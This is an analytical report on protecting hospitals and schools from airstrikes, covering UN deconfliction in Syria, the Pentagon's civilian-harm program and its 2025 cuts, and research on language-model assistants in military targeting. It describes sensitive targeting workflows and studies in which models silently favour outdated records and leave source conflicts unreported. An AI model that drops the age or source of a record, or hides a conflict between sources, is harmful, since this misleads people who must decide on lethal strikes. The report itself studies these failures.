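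The board examined seven attacks from 2019. It found that the coordinates were accurate in three of the four cases below. In the fourth, at Nayrab, OCHA had given notice of both the UN's buildings and the refugee camp as a whole.

| Site | Who received the notification | Probable attacker, in the board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre | Russia | Syrian government ("highly probable") |
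| Kafr Nabutha health centre | Russia | Syrian government and its allies ("plausible") |
| Nayrab refugee camp | US-led coalition and Turkey | Armed opposition or the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham ("probable") |
| Ariha child protection centre | Russia | Syrian government and/or its allies ("highly probable") |

At Nayrab, where 11 people died, neither suspected attacker was on OCHA's mailing list, so the notification could not have reached them even if every office had handled it correctly. The board later recommended notifying armed groups as well, and identifying individual buildings rather than whole camps.

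The other three cases are harder to interpret because OCHA sent the right coordinates to Russia, but the board could not establish whether the Syrian government received them. If Syrian aircraft carried out the attacks, their commanders may have ignored the notifications or never seen them. Syria had also told the UN that terrorists had taken over every health facility in Idlib province, so it might still have refused to put the sites on its list after receiving correct coordinates. The board found no evidence of such a takeover at Rakaya, where staff were treating patients when the bomb fell.

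Security Council Report's *May 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) described all six of the board's attributions as "highly probable", which is stronger than the board's own wording for Kafr Nabutha and Nayrab. The board called none of the four attributions above conclusive. It also investigated only some of the incidents. According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which documents abuses in the war, ten governments had complained that 14 such incidents remained uninvestigated.

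OCHA began changing the system in September 2019, as the board was starting work. It now plots the coordinates on a map and asks the aid group to confirm the map before sending anything to the armed forces. A pharmacist who has copied the wrong number might miss the error when the number is read back, but may notice a pin on the wrong building. OCHA also gives each notification a reference number and asks the recipients to acknowledge it. In January 2021 a panel led by the Norwegian diplomat Jan Egeland began advising the United Nations on further improvements.

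### Did the lists become target lists?

Many Syrian health workers believed that Russia was using the UN's list as a "target menu", according to Middle East Eye's *Russia reportedly bombed four Syrian hospitals in 12 hours*. In May 2019 the UN's humanitarian chief said publicly that he did not know whether anyone was using the information to attack hospitals, but pointed out that many notified sites other than hospitals had not been attacked (Lowcock, 2019, *Briefing to the Security Council on the humanitarian situation in northwest Syria*). Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that by the end of July he had asked Russia what it did with the coordinates and had received no answer.

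The New York Times compiled a list of 182 notified sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April 2019. All 27 were hospitals or clinics. How strongly this suggests that the attackers singled out medical sites depends on how many of the 182 were medical, which the newspaper did not report. If 80 percent were, 27 sites chosen at random would all be medical less than once in 600 tries. If 95 percent were, this would happen about one time in four.

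Even if the attackers clearly preferred to hit hospitals, that would not prove they used the list to find them. Fadi al-Dairi, who chaired an association of aid groups, assumed that Russian and Syrian forces could locate hospitals without the UN's help. One of the newspaper's own cases supports his view. In May 2019 bombs hit a hospital whose notified coordinates pointed to an unrelated building about 765 metres to the north. An attacker who relied only on those coordinates would have bombed the other building. The attacker might still have learned from the list that there was a hospital nearby to look for.

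Investigators could test the charge that the lists guided the attackers by comparing attacks on notified and unnotified hospitals in the same towns, before and after notification. If the charge is true, attacks on a hospital should have become more frequent or more accurate after OCHA sent the hospital's coordinates. Munzer al-Khalil, the head of Idlib's health directorate, said this happened. But Syria and Russia began a major offensive in April 2019, so attacks on hospitals would probably have increased anyway.

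A clinic deciding whether to notify has to consider the risks of both mistaken and deliberate attacks. Suppose it has a 4 percent chance each year of being hit by mistake, and that notification would prevent 77 percent of such strikes. Notifying then reduces the risk of a mistaken strike by about 3 percentage points. If sharing the coordinates raises the risk of a deliberate attack by more than that, the clinic is safer not notifying. MSF stopped giving the UN its coordinates in Syria. Other organisations had less choice, because many donors would not fund a clinic unless it took part, according to al-Khalil.

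Some aid groups hoped that notification would at least make it harder for attackers to claim ignorance in a future trial. That requires proof that the attackers received the notification, which OCHA had not consistently requested before the 2019 changes.

### Telling mistakes, disregard and intent apart

The damage to a notified hospital looks the same whether the crew never received the list of notified sites, neglected to check it, or meant to destroy the hospital. Investigators can tell these cases apart if they can get the records in the table.

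| Evidence | Failure of information | Disregard | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery records | Notification never reached the unit | It arrived, but nobody checked it | Planners opened it and chose the site |
| Speech before firing | Crew describes an enemy position | Someone raises a doubt or a rule, and others go ahead | Crew or commander calls the site a hospital |
| Response to a warning | Attack stops once the commander understands | Attack continues while officers delay | Attack continues or resumes after they understand |
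| Pattern over many strikes | All kinds of notified sites hit | Failures concentrated in careless units | One kind of site hit repeatedly |

A strike can fit more than one category. In Kunduz, the crew didn't have the list, and headquarters had it but failed to check it. A deliberate attack can also begin with a false belief, as when commanders sincerely but wrongly think that fighters have taken over a hospital. Even then, the law normally requires them to warn the staff and allow time for the misuse to stop. The Century Foundation found in June 2019 that neither Russia nor Syria had offered evidence of giving such warnings, which counts against the claim that they were enforcing the rules on misused hospitals.

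The best evidence about individual strikes in Syria comes from recordings. The New York Times obtained flight spotters' logs and Russian air force audio from 5 and 6 May 2019 and matched them to attacks on four notified hospitals. According to The Moscow Times (2019), the logs showed Russian pilots above each hospital when it was hit, and the pilots confirmed each bombing in the audio. This is strong evidence that Russia carried out the strikes, but it does not show what the pilots thought the buildings were, since a pilot can bomb coordinates without knowing what is there. To establish intent, investigators would need the orders that supplied the coordinates and the target folders behind them, which Russia has not published.

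## Human review and the reforms made after earlier errors

A correct database entry or notification protects a hospital only if someone reads it before the strike. After several of the disasters described above, US officials added reviewers, rules and databases to make that more likely, but many of these later lost funding or staff.

In July 1999, Tenet announced measures to prevent another mistake like the Belgrade embassy bombing. The DIA and NIMA had set up rapid procedures for critical database updates, and government agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved or a new one was built. In future wars, the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were. These were sensible responses, but two of the three dealt mainly with diplomatic buildings. No foreign ministry would have told the United States that part of an Iranian naval base had become a primary school.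 Faster database updates could have helped at Minab, but the analyst's 2019 remark never reached the official database.

### The 2022 action plan

In a defence law for 2019, Congress required the Pentagon to put a senior official in charge of policy on civilian casualties. The Pentagon appointed one in October 2018 but took until December 2023 to issue the policy, Instruction 3000.17. By then it had also begun a much larger reform. According to the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, the 2021 Kabul drone strike and a New York Times series on airstrike deaths prompted Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, to start it.

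Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions. One objective was to reduce misidentification and the biases behind it, which the Air Force's inspector general had also urged after the Kabul strike. The Pentagon placed specialists in its regional commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training, research and analysis. Congress required the Center by law.

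The Defense Department's Inspector General (2026) judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's objectives and partly completed four others. Some problems predated any cuts. Fourteen offices and commands had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until the plan's final year. Users testing a new database of civilian-harm incidents found it unusable.

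### What a red team does

A red team is a group of staff who challenge a plan independently of the people who made it. The action plan called for red teams to help prevent mistaken identification, sometimes as a set step in targeting and otherwise throughout planning.

In the first section's invented example of a communications centre in an office block, a red team might assume that the building is a clinic and ask which facts in the target folder would then be different. The roof could have an antenna in either case, but the list of tenants would differ. The team would also check the date of the newest image and whether two apparently separate sources had repeated the same report.

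The civilian-harm specialists checked that proposed targets were military, helped compile no-strike lists, told commanders where many civilians lived and suggested smaller weapons, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

The public evidence that this work changes decisions is mostly testimony. In Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), current and former officials described staff who acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes, but they did not identify a strike that a commander cancelled as a result. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on assessing civilian harm, told Senate aides that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered reviews of mistaken special operations strikes and used the findings to require changes. Bryant lost his job in the later cuts and has an interest in defending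 the program, but that interest does not easily explain his praise for a serving commander.

In 2024, the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set performance measures for the plan, which might have produced better evidence, but the Pentagon refused. One inexpensive test would be to give ordinary reviewers and a red team practice folders with known errors, such as a school recorded as a barracks, and compare how many errors each group catches.

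The Army reopened a school for red teams and held its first course in the autumn of 2023, but later stopped paying for the instructors. The Joint Staff and the Center then began looking into whether a university centre in Albany, New York, could provide the training.

### The cuts of 2025

Soon after taking office in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the civilian-harm staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the program. Nine chose the 65 percent cut because it preserved the most of the program. The other two rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole program. Central Command wanted to keep its full team and warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

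This is significant support, because commanders would bear any delay that the reviewers caused. Hegseth cut more deeply than any of them had recommended.

| Staff | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time (Defense One); fewer than 20 (Torpey) |
| Central Command | 16 (Defense One); 10 (Torpey) | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center | 40 | 9 |

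The figures for the Center come from its own annual report, which The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) described before the Pentagon released it. Torpey relays what officials told Bloomberg. Senators added, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), that the Pentagon had closed the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and removed specialists from the teams that develop targets.

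In April 2025, Central Command told The Intercept (2025) that its civilian-harm team would continue its work. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later confirmed that the team had been cut from ten people to one but said the other nine were still focused on reducing civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut from 10 employees*. ProPublica reported that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. The command may have had more people working on civilian harm than the table suggests, but nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

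A larger team would have had a reasonable chance of finding the school. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have started checking the no-strike list months before the war, and the school had a website and a painted playground. But commanders would also have had to listen to the team, and CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Former staff told ProPublica in July that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths.

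### The Pentagon's reasons and the response in Congress

Officials told Defense One that Hegseth regarded the program as "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". He later promised generals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's civilian leadership argued that the program was redundant.

Whether an extra review is redundant depends on what the reviewers look at. In the illustrative example of 1,000 ageing records, ordinary reviewers missed about seven wrong ones. If a red team independently caught 60 percent of those, about three would remain. If it only consulted the same database, it might miss all seven. So the Army's argument would hold for a team that repeated existing checks, but would be less persuasive for one that searched for new evidence.

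In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, but Congress has not done so. In December 2025 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department was complying with the law, because it had appointed the required official and the Center still had full-time staff. He added that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general replied that the law also assigns specific tasks, and that Colby had not explained how the remaining staff would do them. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not formally announced a decision on the program, but offices across the department had already stopped much of the work.

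That month, after the Minab strike, Colby proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size. His plan would let the regional commands rebuild their teams and would move the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One reported in August that a partial revival was possible. It said Colby's memo justified the posts by the need to investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay victims. All of this work happens after a strike, so the 70 posts would not necessarily mean more people checking target folders.

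Democrats in Congress pressed for more. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reported that Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary in May that the Army was breaking the law by defunding civilian harm reduction work. In July, ten lawmakers sent Hegseth 20 questions about it. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations* urged Congress to respond to the inspector general's findings.

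Congress had a chance to do so in the annual defence bill. By late July the House had passed its version, and the Senate was due to consider its own in the autumn, according to *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary by the trade association ASA. A table by JINSA (2026), a Washington research institute, lists a provision on "Civilian Harm Mitigation Investigations" in both versions. The provision's title suggests that it would increase scrutiny of past strikes rather than restore the lost posts.

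The United States also withdrew from work with its allies. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended that September's meeting of a group the country had helped found.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Using Maven software, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. Smaller teams have fewer people who might happen to know that a building is the wrong one, as a CIA officer did in 1999. Whether team members question what the software shows them also matters more.

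Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People can make an error of commission by following the system's bad advice, or an error of omission by missing a problem because the system raised no alarm.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

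People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. A little familiarity may make people too confident in a tool. But changing an answer was sometimes correct, so these rates measure openness to AI advice rather than mistakes.

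Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those are percentages of all trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

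The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap, but the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also students identifying aircraft on a screen, so their results may not apply to officers under pressure to approve a thousand targets.

Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust the more common problem. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The researchers counted 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 that should have had AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions.

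The Aegis system on the *Vincennes* tracked the airliner correctly but left the crew to work out what it was. The case has been cited as a real example of a crew distrusting its system, on the mistaken claim that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis.

The experiment did not measure errors of omission, which are closer to what officials described at Minab, where some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records. Researchers could test for them by giving officers target folders and software that flags some stale records but misses others, then comparing how many of the missed records officers find with and without the software. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the help they received was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same is true of targeting, officers may be least alert when using the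 most reliable software.

### The cost of delay

Opponents of the civilian-harm program told ProPublica that the laws of war and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. Delays can indeed be deadly, since a missile launcher may fire on a city while reviewers discuss whether to strike it, and troops under attack cannot wait for a red team.

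A simple calculation shows when a review is likely to save lives. Let p be the chance that the target is wrong, d the chance that the review catches the mistake, and H the number of civilians a mistaken strike would kill. Let e be the chance that a real target escapes during the review, and L the number of people it would then kill. On average, the review saves lives if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × e × L.

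Suppose, for illustration, that 3.4 percent of targets are wrong, the review catches half of these mistakes, a mistaken strike kills 20 civilians, and an escaped target kills five people. The review then saves an average of 0.34 lives per target, so it is worth the delay if the chance of escape is below about 7 percent. A building easily meets that condition. A launcher with a 40 percent chance of escaping does not, because the delay would lead to about 1.9 deaths on average.

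The result changes if the identification is weak. If the chance of a wrong target is 30 percent, as it might be for a man identified only by his phone, the review saves three lives on average. Even with a 40 percent chance that the target escapes, the delay leads to only 1.4 deaths on average.

Mistaken strikes also harm military operations. A Tomahawk that hits a school, for example, can't be used against the enemy's missile launchers. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that misidentification wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties to deal with the aftermath.

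Staff time is the main limit on checking fixed targets. If a proper check takes two hours, 1,000 target folders need 2,000 hours of work. Ten people working ten-hour days could finish in 20 days, but one person would need 200. A command can do much of this work before a war starts if it keeps ten reviewers in peacetime instead of hiring them after the first strikes.

AI may make these checks faster. The Intercept reported that an AI assistant developed by the Center cut the time for producing civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. A similar reduction would shorten a two-hour check to less than four minutes, so one person could check 1,000 folders in about 60 hours. But the reported result covers only speed, and a quick assessment that misses a school would give a commander false confidence.

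## How AI agents can pass on and multiply bad records

A reviewer who works through a language model may read only the model's summary of a target record, and that summary can leave out details that would have raised doubts. Language models can also invent facts, but the errors in this section start from a genuine record that has gone out of date.

### Language models in Maven

The Maven Smart System puts information from many military and intelligence sources on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in satellite and drone pictures with a yellow box. A user can use the same program to pick a possible target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

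Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. The Arms Control Association reports that with Claude added, commanders could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Unpublished Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe two more tools, one that works on documents users upload and one that gives assistants access to an organisation's own information.

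The Pentagon has since dropped Claude, after Anthropic insisted on limits to its use in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). People who build applications choose the model themselves, so we may learn little about the model an officer is using by testing a different one.

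People still confirm the labels that software puts on images, choose the weapon and approve the strike. Officers are supposed to review every target. Sankar denied that AI picks the targets. His denial can be true even if a model draws up the list people pick from, and the list's order and wording affect what they examine. In the Minab case, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* suggests that a chatbot was not decisive.

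### One old record, from search to summary

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from documents fetched from a database instead of from its training alone. Palantir's description of its assistants fits this technique, though how they search and rank records does not appear to be public.

The communications centre from the first section shows how the technique handles a stale record. Suppose the enemy army left the office block in 2021 and a clinic moved in (the dates and numbers in this example are illustrative). The database has two passages about the building. A 2014 target record describes an army communications centre, which an analyst located from one informant's report, graded C3. A 2023 remark describes an office block with ambulances at the side door and no antenna.

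An officer asks the assistant for army communications centres in the district. The software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as it has already done for every stored passage. It then scores each passage by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

Here q is the question's list and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real lists have hundreds of entries or more, most with no obvious meaning on their own, but three labelled entries are enough for this example.

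| Text | Communications | Building | Medical | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's question | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| 2014 target record | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2023 remark | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.18 |

The formula doesn't account for dates, and it scores the old record higher because the officer's question uses the same terms. Anyone looking for communications centres will use words from the outdated description, while the passage that could correct it is about ambulances.

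The software ranks the passages and gives the model the top few, perhaps five, along with the question. The 2023 remark ranks too low to be included. The model then writes, "An army communications centre operates from the office block." The sentence is fluent and in the present tense, but it omits the record's age, the source's grade and how the analyst found the building.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often search returns outdated text. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, collected facts that had changed, and built a search engine that searched both the old and new versions of the articles. When the engine ignored dates, its top five results included an outdated document for 88.4 percent of questions and a current one for 87.1 percent. When it gave older documents less weight, the figures fell to 49.5 and 70.2 percent.

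The weighting therefore removed many outdated documents but also some of the correct ones. The same would happen with targets. If the software multiplied each score by e^(−t²/50), where t is the passage's age in years, then in 2026 the 12-year-old record would drop from 0.96 to 0.05 and the three-year-old remark only from 0.18 to 0.15, so the remark would rank higher. But a 2014 record of a missile silo would get the same penalty, although it is probably still correct. No weighting can help if the correction is outside the searchable collection, as the 2019 remark about Minab may have been.

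### Summaries that lose the age and source

An AI model's summary often goes to a person or program that summarises it again. If each one keeps the warning about a record's age 80 percent of the time (an illustrative figure), the warning remains after four steps only 41 percent of the time. The claim itself is kept nearly every time because it is the point of the summary. The same thing happened without AI in 1999, when reviewers received the Belgrade coordinates without being told that they rested on guesswork.

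Ordinary software can prevent much of this by attaching the date, grade and method to every sentence that draws on a record, so that the model does not have to repeat them. But a record can have several dates, and showing the wrong one can mislead. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of Wikipedia revisions. One pair gave an ice hockey player's old and new teams. Each revision carried the date of its text and a supposed download date, which has no bearing on which text is newer.

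The researchers then swapped the two download dates, which were a day apart, so that the older text had the date matching the one in the question. This change alone lowered the share of correct answers from five openly available models by 38 to 51 percentage points on 595 pages. Telling the models not to choose by download date barely helped, and the loss was still 38 to 51 points on a smaller set of 128 pages.

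When someone reviews a target record using old pictures, the review can put a new date on an old description. An AI model may then treat the description as current because the record is marked "reviewed 2025". The record should therefore show when someone last observed the building, separately from when someone last opened or approved the record.

### Choosing between documents without saying so

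Even if the search finds both the old record and its correction, the model may use the old one and not mention the conflict. Ouyang and colleagues tested three models on 10,000 questions, supplying one current passage and two irrelevant ones for each. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 93 percent correctly and 4 percent wrongly, and replied to the rest that it did not know. When the researchers added one outdated passage, it answered 81 percent correctly and 15 percent wrongly. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave correct answers to 77 percent of the questions without the outdated passage and 54 percent with it.

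The prompt dated every passage and instructed the models to prefer the latest information, but the order of the passages still greatly affected the results. On a scale that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Llama 70B scored 79 with the newest passage first and 54 with the oldest first. Qwen scored 5 with the newest first and 48 with the oldest first. A model that relied on the dates would have scored about the same in either order.

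*HoH* used models from 2024, but newer ones had trouble with a harder test. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) has 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules, which the government often amends. A model had to work out which version applied on a given date. The best of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 68.5 percent across the tasks. When the question confidently stated the wrong version, the best score was 26.7 percent. The test also mixed Bengali and English and used two calendars, which made it harder, so these scores do not measure trouble with dates alone.

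A model may also abandon its own correct answer when given an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and company policies where the right answer had changed. They asked each question first without a document, then with one that had been correct before the change. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, but abandoned 74 of those answers when given the outdated one.

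The wording of the prompt explains part of this effect. With a neutral prompt, an outdated document caused a Llama model to change 30 percent of its correct answers and a Qwen model to change 37 percent. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their memory, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Developers of a military assistant have good reason to include such an instruction, since they want answers from the official records rather than from the model's memory. The instruction reduces invented answers but makes the model more dependent on the records.

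The experiment most like the Minab case involves an official entry that contradicts other evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave models the titles, dates and summaries of an old internet technical standard and its replacement, and asked them to check an answer that cited the old one. The researchers removed any statement that the old standard had been replaced, so the models had to infer it. In some runs, the researchers also added a line from a deliberately incomplete register, which wrongly listed the old standard as "in force". The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught.

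| Model | Both documents | Documents and the wrong entry | The same, with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every model performed worse with the register entry, even though the models still had the documents that had previously led them to the right answer. In most of the cases they missed, their replies contained no objection, so someone reading only the replies would not have known that the sources conflicted.

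Conflicts between the register and the documents went unreported partly because the form the models had to fill in had no option for reporting them. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, and the other three models used it three times at most. A targeting assistant should have such an option too, but its developers would have to test whether their chosen model uses it.

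### Newer models and clearer instructions

The strongest evidence of progress comes from Oh and colleagues, who also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in 2026. Swapping the download dates had only small effects on these two models. Letting a model reason before it answers can also help, and it cut the loss from 30 to 11 points for Qwen3.5, an older open model.

Given these results, the newest models probably would not do as badly on *HoH* as those of 2024. But ignoring an irrelevant date is easier than doubting an official database, which GPT-5.5 did poorly. Shah and colleagues did not test its successors, which may do better.

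Telling a model exactly what to check for often works. The warning that the register was incomplete restored nearly all the lost catches for three of the four models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of 48 valid standards as replaced, compared with none when it relied on the register. It had made the same number of false alarms with no register, which suggests that the warning led it to ignore the register rather than compare it with the documents. The warning helped Gemma much less, so a command that switches models should test its warnings again.

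Stating when a document stops applying is even more effective. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their cases and asked the models about one date when the old advice was still valid and one when it was not. Given only the dates, the models changed their answers little. When the prompt stated when the advice had expired, Qwen 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the expiry date was in a sentence or a table.

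A target record could have an expiry date too, based on the Joint Chiefs' limits on the age of intelligence. A medical body announces when its advice changes, but nobody tells the DIA when a naval building becomes a school, so the expiry date would mean only that someone should check the site again. That could still be useful, because a model that reliably follows expiry dates could refuse to list the target until someone had done so. Commanders could bypass such a warning, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

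### How far civilian tests carry over

All these experiments used civilian documents, and their error rates cannot be applied directly to targeting. The researchers chose questions whose answers had changed, whereas most target records are probably still correct. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 34 of 1,000 records are stale, and that the assistant has a newer document contradicting each of them. If it missed the conflict as often as GPT-5.5 did with the wrong register entry, about 21 stale records would go undetected without the warning, and one or two with it.

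That calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because many stale records have no newer document to contradict them. A correction may also be less clear than a Wikipedia sentence. For example, a remark about a new wall gives a model much less information than one that identifies a school. And a model may have a lot of information about medicine but none about one building in a provincial town, in which case the record is its only evidence.

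However, most of these tests gave the model a fixed set of passages and asked for an answer, while an AI agent can run a second search, ask for a newer image or look for the building on a public map. Military developers can also write better instructions than some of the experiments used. A fair test would give the models now in Maven real target folders with known errors and measure how often the final summary mentions the record's age or conflicting information. Only the military and its contractors could run this test, and no such results are public.

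### Copies that look like confirmation

Later searches can return an assistant's own summaries. Suppose an agent writes a weekly briefing on enemy communications and saves it in the collection it searches. Each briefing repeats that the army uses the office block. Because the agent wrote the briefings in answer to the same question, they may match that question even better than the 2014 record does. After five weeks, all five passages the search returns could come from the agent's own briefings. The remark about the ambulances is then even less likely to reach the model, and so is the original record with its date and grade.

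An officer would see five documents from five different weeks that agree with one another. This is circular validation, as in the 1999 check of the Belgrade coordinates. Even if the DIA corrects the 2014 record, the copies in the five briefings will still describe a communications centre.

Models tend to favour the answer that more documents support. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a test built from 500 ambiguous questions, such as when Michael Jordan was born, where the name could mean the basketball player or a professor. For each question, a model received five or six documents on average. Some supported different valid answers, and others were irrelevant or contained a false answer. The model scored only if it gave every valid answer and no false one.

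Llama 3.3 70B did this for 32.6 percent of the questions when it read all the documents together. A separate experiment used questions with two valid answers, keeping one document for the first answer and raising the number for the second from one to three. Performance fell by up to 8 percent because the model more often left out the answer with less support. Adding up to three documents that supported the same false answer cut performance by 46 percent.

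Wang and colleagues tried to protect the minority view by giving each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies then debated their answers, and another copy combined the results. This raised Llama's score to 34.4 percent, the best in the study but still low. Even this result calls for caution, because the models are now old. In addition, the document-by-document method in a follow-up, *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), beat simpler methods on Chinese and English texts written to a template but did worse than them on more natural texts.

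Debate would not solve the problem of the five briefings either, because five copies of the model would each repeat the same old claim. A better approach would be for the software to link every summary to its source records and count those records instead of the summaries. The officer would then see "one source, 2014" beside each of the five briefings. The software could also mark the briefings as outdated whenever someone corrected the record.

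### More targets in less time

Even if AI left the error rate unchanged, more targets would mean more mistakes. Hamre reported one wrongly located target among about 900 in the 78-day Kosovo campaign. At that rate, 1,000 targets a day would include about one that was wrongly located.

A rate based on a single case is very uncertain. One error in 900 is compatible with true rates from about one in 36,000 to one in 160, using the usual 95 percent range. Adding the three other misidentifications that Hamre listed gives four in 900. The table applies these rates to the first day of the Iran war and to the first 38 days, in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, according to the White House.

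| Assumed error rate | Wrong targets in 1,000 | Wrong targets in 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| One in 900 | 1.1 | 14 |
| Four in 900, with the three misidentifications | 4.4 | 58 |
| High end of the range | 6.2 | 80 |

These figures show that an error rate low enough to cause only one scandal in an eleven-week war could cause one every few days at the 2026 pace of strikes. They are not estimates of what happened in Iran, where the records, weapons and rules were different.

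The rate may change, however. Sankar, whose company sells the software, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If those 50 people worked eight-hour days and five-day weeks, they spent about four hours on each strike, while the one person spends about 14 seconds. Much of the time saved had probably gone to matching weapons to targets, which does not require anyone to question the record. But a planner who spent four hours on a strike had some chance of noticing that a building looked wrong, and 14 seconds leaves very little time for that.

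Planning with one program also makes errors less independent. If 34 of 1,000 records are stale and 50 analysts handle 20 records each, the average analyst has fewer than one stale record, so an analyst who never checks dates will do limited damage. If one AI assistant that also fails to check dates prepares all 1,000 records, it can pass on all 34 stale ones. Repairing the assistant would affect every record just as quickly, but someone would have to notice the fault first.

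## Automated checks that compare sources

A cross-source check is an automated comparison of a target record with other sources to find contradictions before a strike. The speed that lets a single AI assistant pass on every stale record in a target list would also let software check every record. Anyone who had looked up the Minab site on a public map would have found a school there. A checking program would run that search for every target, including those nobody has reason to doubt.

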